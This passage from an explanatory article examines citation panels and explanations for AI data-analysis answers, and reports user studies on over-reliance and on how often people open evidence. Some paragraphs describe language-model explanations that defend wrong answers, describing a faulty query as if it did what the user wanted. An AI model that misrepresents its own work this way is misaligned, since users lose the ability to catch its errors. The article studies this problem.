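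The agent then writes its answer and wraps each claim in a tag that names the results behind it. In simplified form:

```
<cite referenceIds="cell-6 - cell-7">31.3%</cite> of visitors
left between the cart and the checkout.
```

Here `cell-6` is the 67.3% and `cell-7` is the 36%. When the reader points at the number, a panel shows the two selections (mobile devices, South Africa), the stages of the purchase with their percentages, and the subtraction. The tag can also combine results by addition, multiplication, division or comparison, so it covers some of the derived figures that Solatorio left to future work. It can be applied to a phrase without digits too, such as "a substantial proportion".

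A panel like this could help users catch many of the shop's errors. Beside a revenue figure of 275, it could show the March orders (360), the refunds (85) and the subtraction, so a manager who wanted gross revenue would see that the right figure was 360. Beside a figure meant to cover only the northern region, the panel would show a filter for March but none for the region.

The design also has limits. The agent can perform only the operations in its set, though developers can add more. It chooses the references, so a citation can point to the wrong cell. Readers also still have to notice for themselves when a selection is missing.

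### Errors marked in red

Law and colleagues tested the citations in two experiments, each with 90 people who did some data analysis at work. The second is the experiment with four planted errors in ten statements, and its third group of 30 people saw citation panels. The first had the same design, but all ten statements were correct. The table shows the average ratings on the scale from −3 to +3.

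| What participants saw | First experiment: right statements | Second experiment: right statements | Second experiment: wrong statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and output | 2.44 | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Citations | 2.55 | 2.79 | −2.17 |

In the second experiment, the researchers marked each false claim in red, along with the conflicting evidence in the panel. A participant could have rated every statement correctly by looking at the colour, without reading any of the steps. So the drop from 1.63 to −2.17 does not establish that citations make people very good at recognising errors.

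The first experiment did use unmarked citations, but it contained no wrong statements. So neither experiment shows whether people can find an error from a citation panel alone. To test that, researchers would need a group that sees wrong statements with unmarked panels. Another group that sees red marks without panels would show whether the panels help people more than the marks alone do.

The comparison is still informative about fact-checkers, which are a different product. Law and colleagues intend the red marks for a second AI agent that checks claims after someone has made them. A red mark with the right figure beside it is useful when a coworker's report misquotes a number, but if the chatbot wrote the claim, it would be simpler to correct the number before anyone sees it.

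A real fact-checker would make mistakes, unlike the researchers' marks, which were always right. In *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025), a benchmark of 2,018 queries that experts had examined for errors of meaning, language models were right on average 75% of the time about whether a query was wrong. Suppose a checker is right 75% of the time about both right and wrong answers, and 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. It would mark 75 of the wrong answers in red, along with 225 right ones. Three quarters of the red marks would be false alarms, so users might soon ignore the marks. The other 25 wrong answers would have no warning. Newer models are probably better at this, but a second agent that interprets an ambiguous question the same way as the first would still find nothing wrong.

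In the first experiment, people who saw code rated the statements far higher than people who saw none, although 17 of the 30 were beginners or had never programmed. They did not rate their understanding of the agent's steps significantly higher (1.47 against 1.00, on a scale from −3 to +3). Some may have found the right number in the printed output, which is a sensible check, but others may have trusted a statement more just because it came with code.

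The second experiment had a similar result. After seeing four wrong statements out of ten, the code group still rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 1.80 on average, compared with 1.37 for the group without explanations and 0.77 for the group with red marks. The difference between the code group and the group without explanations could be due to chance. One member of the code group explained that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs".

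### When an explanation defends a wrong answer

Accepting wrong answers out of misplaced trust in a system is called over-reliance, and studies of AI answers outside data analysis suggest that explanations can cause it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictitious AI, half of them wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. These are the shares of answers that people agreed with:

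| What came with the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so without explanations or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Explanations made both right and wrong answers more convincing, while sources made right answers more convincing and wrong answers less convincing.

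Part of the reason is that the sources were real web pages with mostly accurate information, so they could contradict a wrong answer. A query record rarely does this. It can expose a misquoted number, but when there is a silent error in the query, the wrong figure still matches the record. The reader then has to compare the figure with a separate source, such as last month's finance report.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared original evidence with an AI's account of it. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation by a language model. The acceptance rates below follow from the published averages:

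| Evidence | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 46 s |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 33 s |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 25 s |

People who read the explanations missed more than twice as many errors as people with the full article. But they also accepted almost every right answer, so the three groups' overall accuracy was similar, between 81% and 86%.

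The same model wrote both the answers and the explanations, but Irons and colleagues had told it to invent plausible wrong answers and then justify them, so the study did not test whether a model repeats its own mistakes. Sometimes the model explained why an answer was wrong instead. The instructions told participants that a different AI had checked the answer and would say whether it was correct, so trusting the explanation was more reasonable than it looks.

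No published study seems to have measured how often a model's explanation of its own SQL repeats the error in the query. The rate probably depends on whether the model has to describe the query or justify the answer. A description that repeats the error is useful, because a reader can see from it that the query counted gross revenue. Xu, Lin and Ma found that descriptions of a query almost always matched the SQL. A justification is more likely to present what the user wanted as what the query does. For the faulty join, the model might write "This subtracts March refunds from March orders," which is how the manager would describe the correct calculation.

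When a model misreads a question, its explanation starts from the same misreading, which is another reason the explanation may support a wrong result. For example, the model would take "north" to mean the northern warehouse in both the query and the explanation. Explanations written by fixed rules, like those of STEPS, avoid a model's tendency to justify its answer, but they describe a wrong column as fluently as the right one.

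Explanations can also reveal an error. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. In one case, the answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, or about half. People agreed with 70% of such answers, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent, so they usually missed the contradiction or were not swayed by it.

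### How many people open the evidence

In the experiments by Law and colleagues, the citation panel was already open beside each statement, but in a real product the reader has to hover over the number or click it to see the citation. The argument for showing the query depends on readers doing this, which is its fifth premise.

Kim and colleagues recorded every click on a source. Each of the 308 participants had four answers with links, and 189 never opened one. Another 45 opened at least one link for each of the four answers. Participants opened a source for 26% of the answers that had one. The rate was 64% in an earlier study, in which 16 people used ChatGPT while saying their thoughts aloud to the researchers. People probably check more when someone is watching, so supervised laboratory studies may overestimate how often people check sources in an office.

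When the AI got a question wrong, participants answered it correctly only 37% of the time even if they had opened a source, compared with 24% if they had not. More careful people may be more likely to open sources, so opening one may explain only part of the difference.

Some studies exclude participants who don't check the evidence. Irons and colleagues dropped a participant's answers about an article if that person had not opened the evidence often enough, and recruited replacements for participants who repeatedly fell short. This is reasonable for comparing kinds of evidence, but the resulting miss rates, 19% to 60%, describe only people who looked, not those who never open the evidence and so get no help from it.

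How often people open the record can have a large effect on the overall miss rate. Suppose they open it for a quarter of all answers, catch 70% of the errors when they do, and catch none otherwise. They then catch 17.5% of all errors and miss 82.5%. They could do better by opening the record mainly when a figure looks odd, but this does not help with a wrong figure that looks normal, such as 175. A better record can raise the 70%, but getting people to check more than a quarter of answers requires something they see without clicking, such as a line under the figure that reads "March orders minus refunds, all regions".

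Even people who look at the evidence and become doubtful do not always act on their doubts. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers and engineers at NASA edited drafts that a language model had written about scientific papers. They did one task with ordinary links to passages in the papers and the other with the PaperTrail tool, which splits each of the AI's answers into separate claims, matches them with evidence in the papers, and shows which claims lack support and what the answer left out.

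Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with ordinary links (3.7 against 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7), but they changed the drafts no more. On average, the edited text was 75% similar to the draft with PaperTrail and 73% with ordinary links. This measure counts changed words, not corrected errors, so a few important corrections would hardly affect it. PaperTrail was also slow and participants found it harder to use, which may have discouraged them.

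More than half of them mentioned a lack of time. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task, and one participant reported having "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". An employee who asks an AI agent for a figure minutes before a meeting is under similar pressure and may use the figure despite doubting it.
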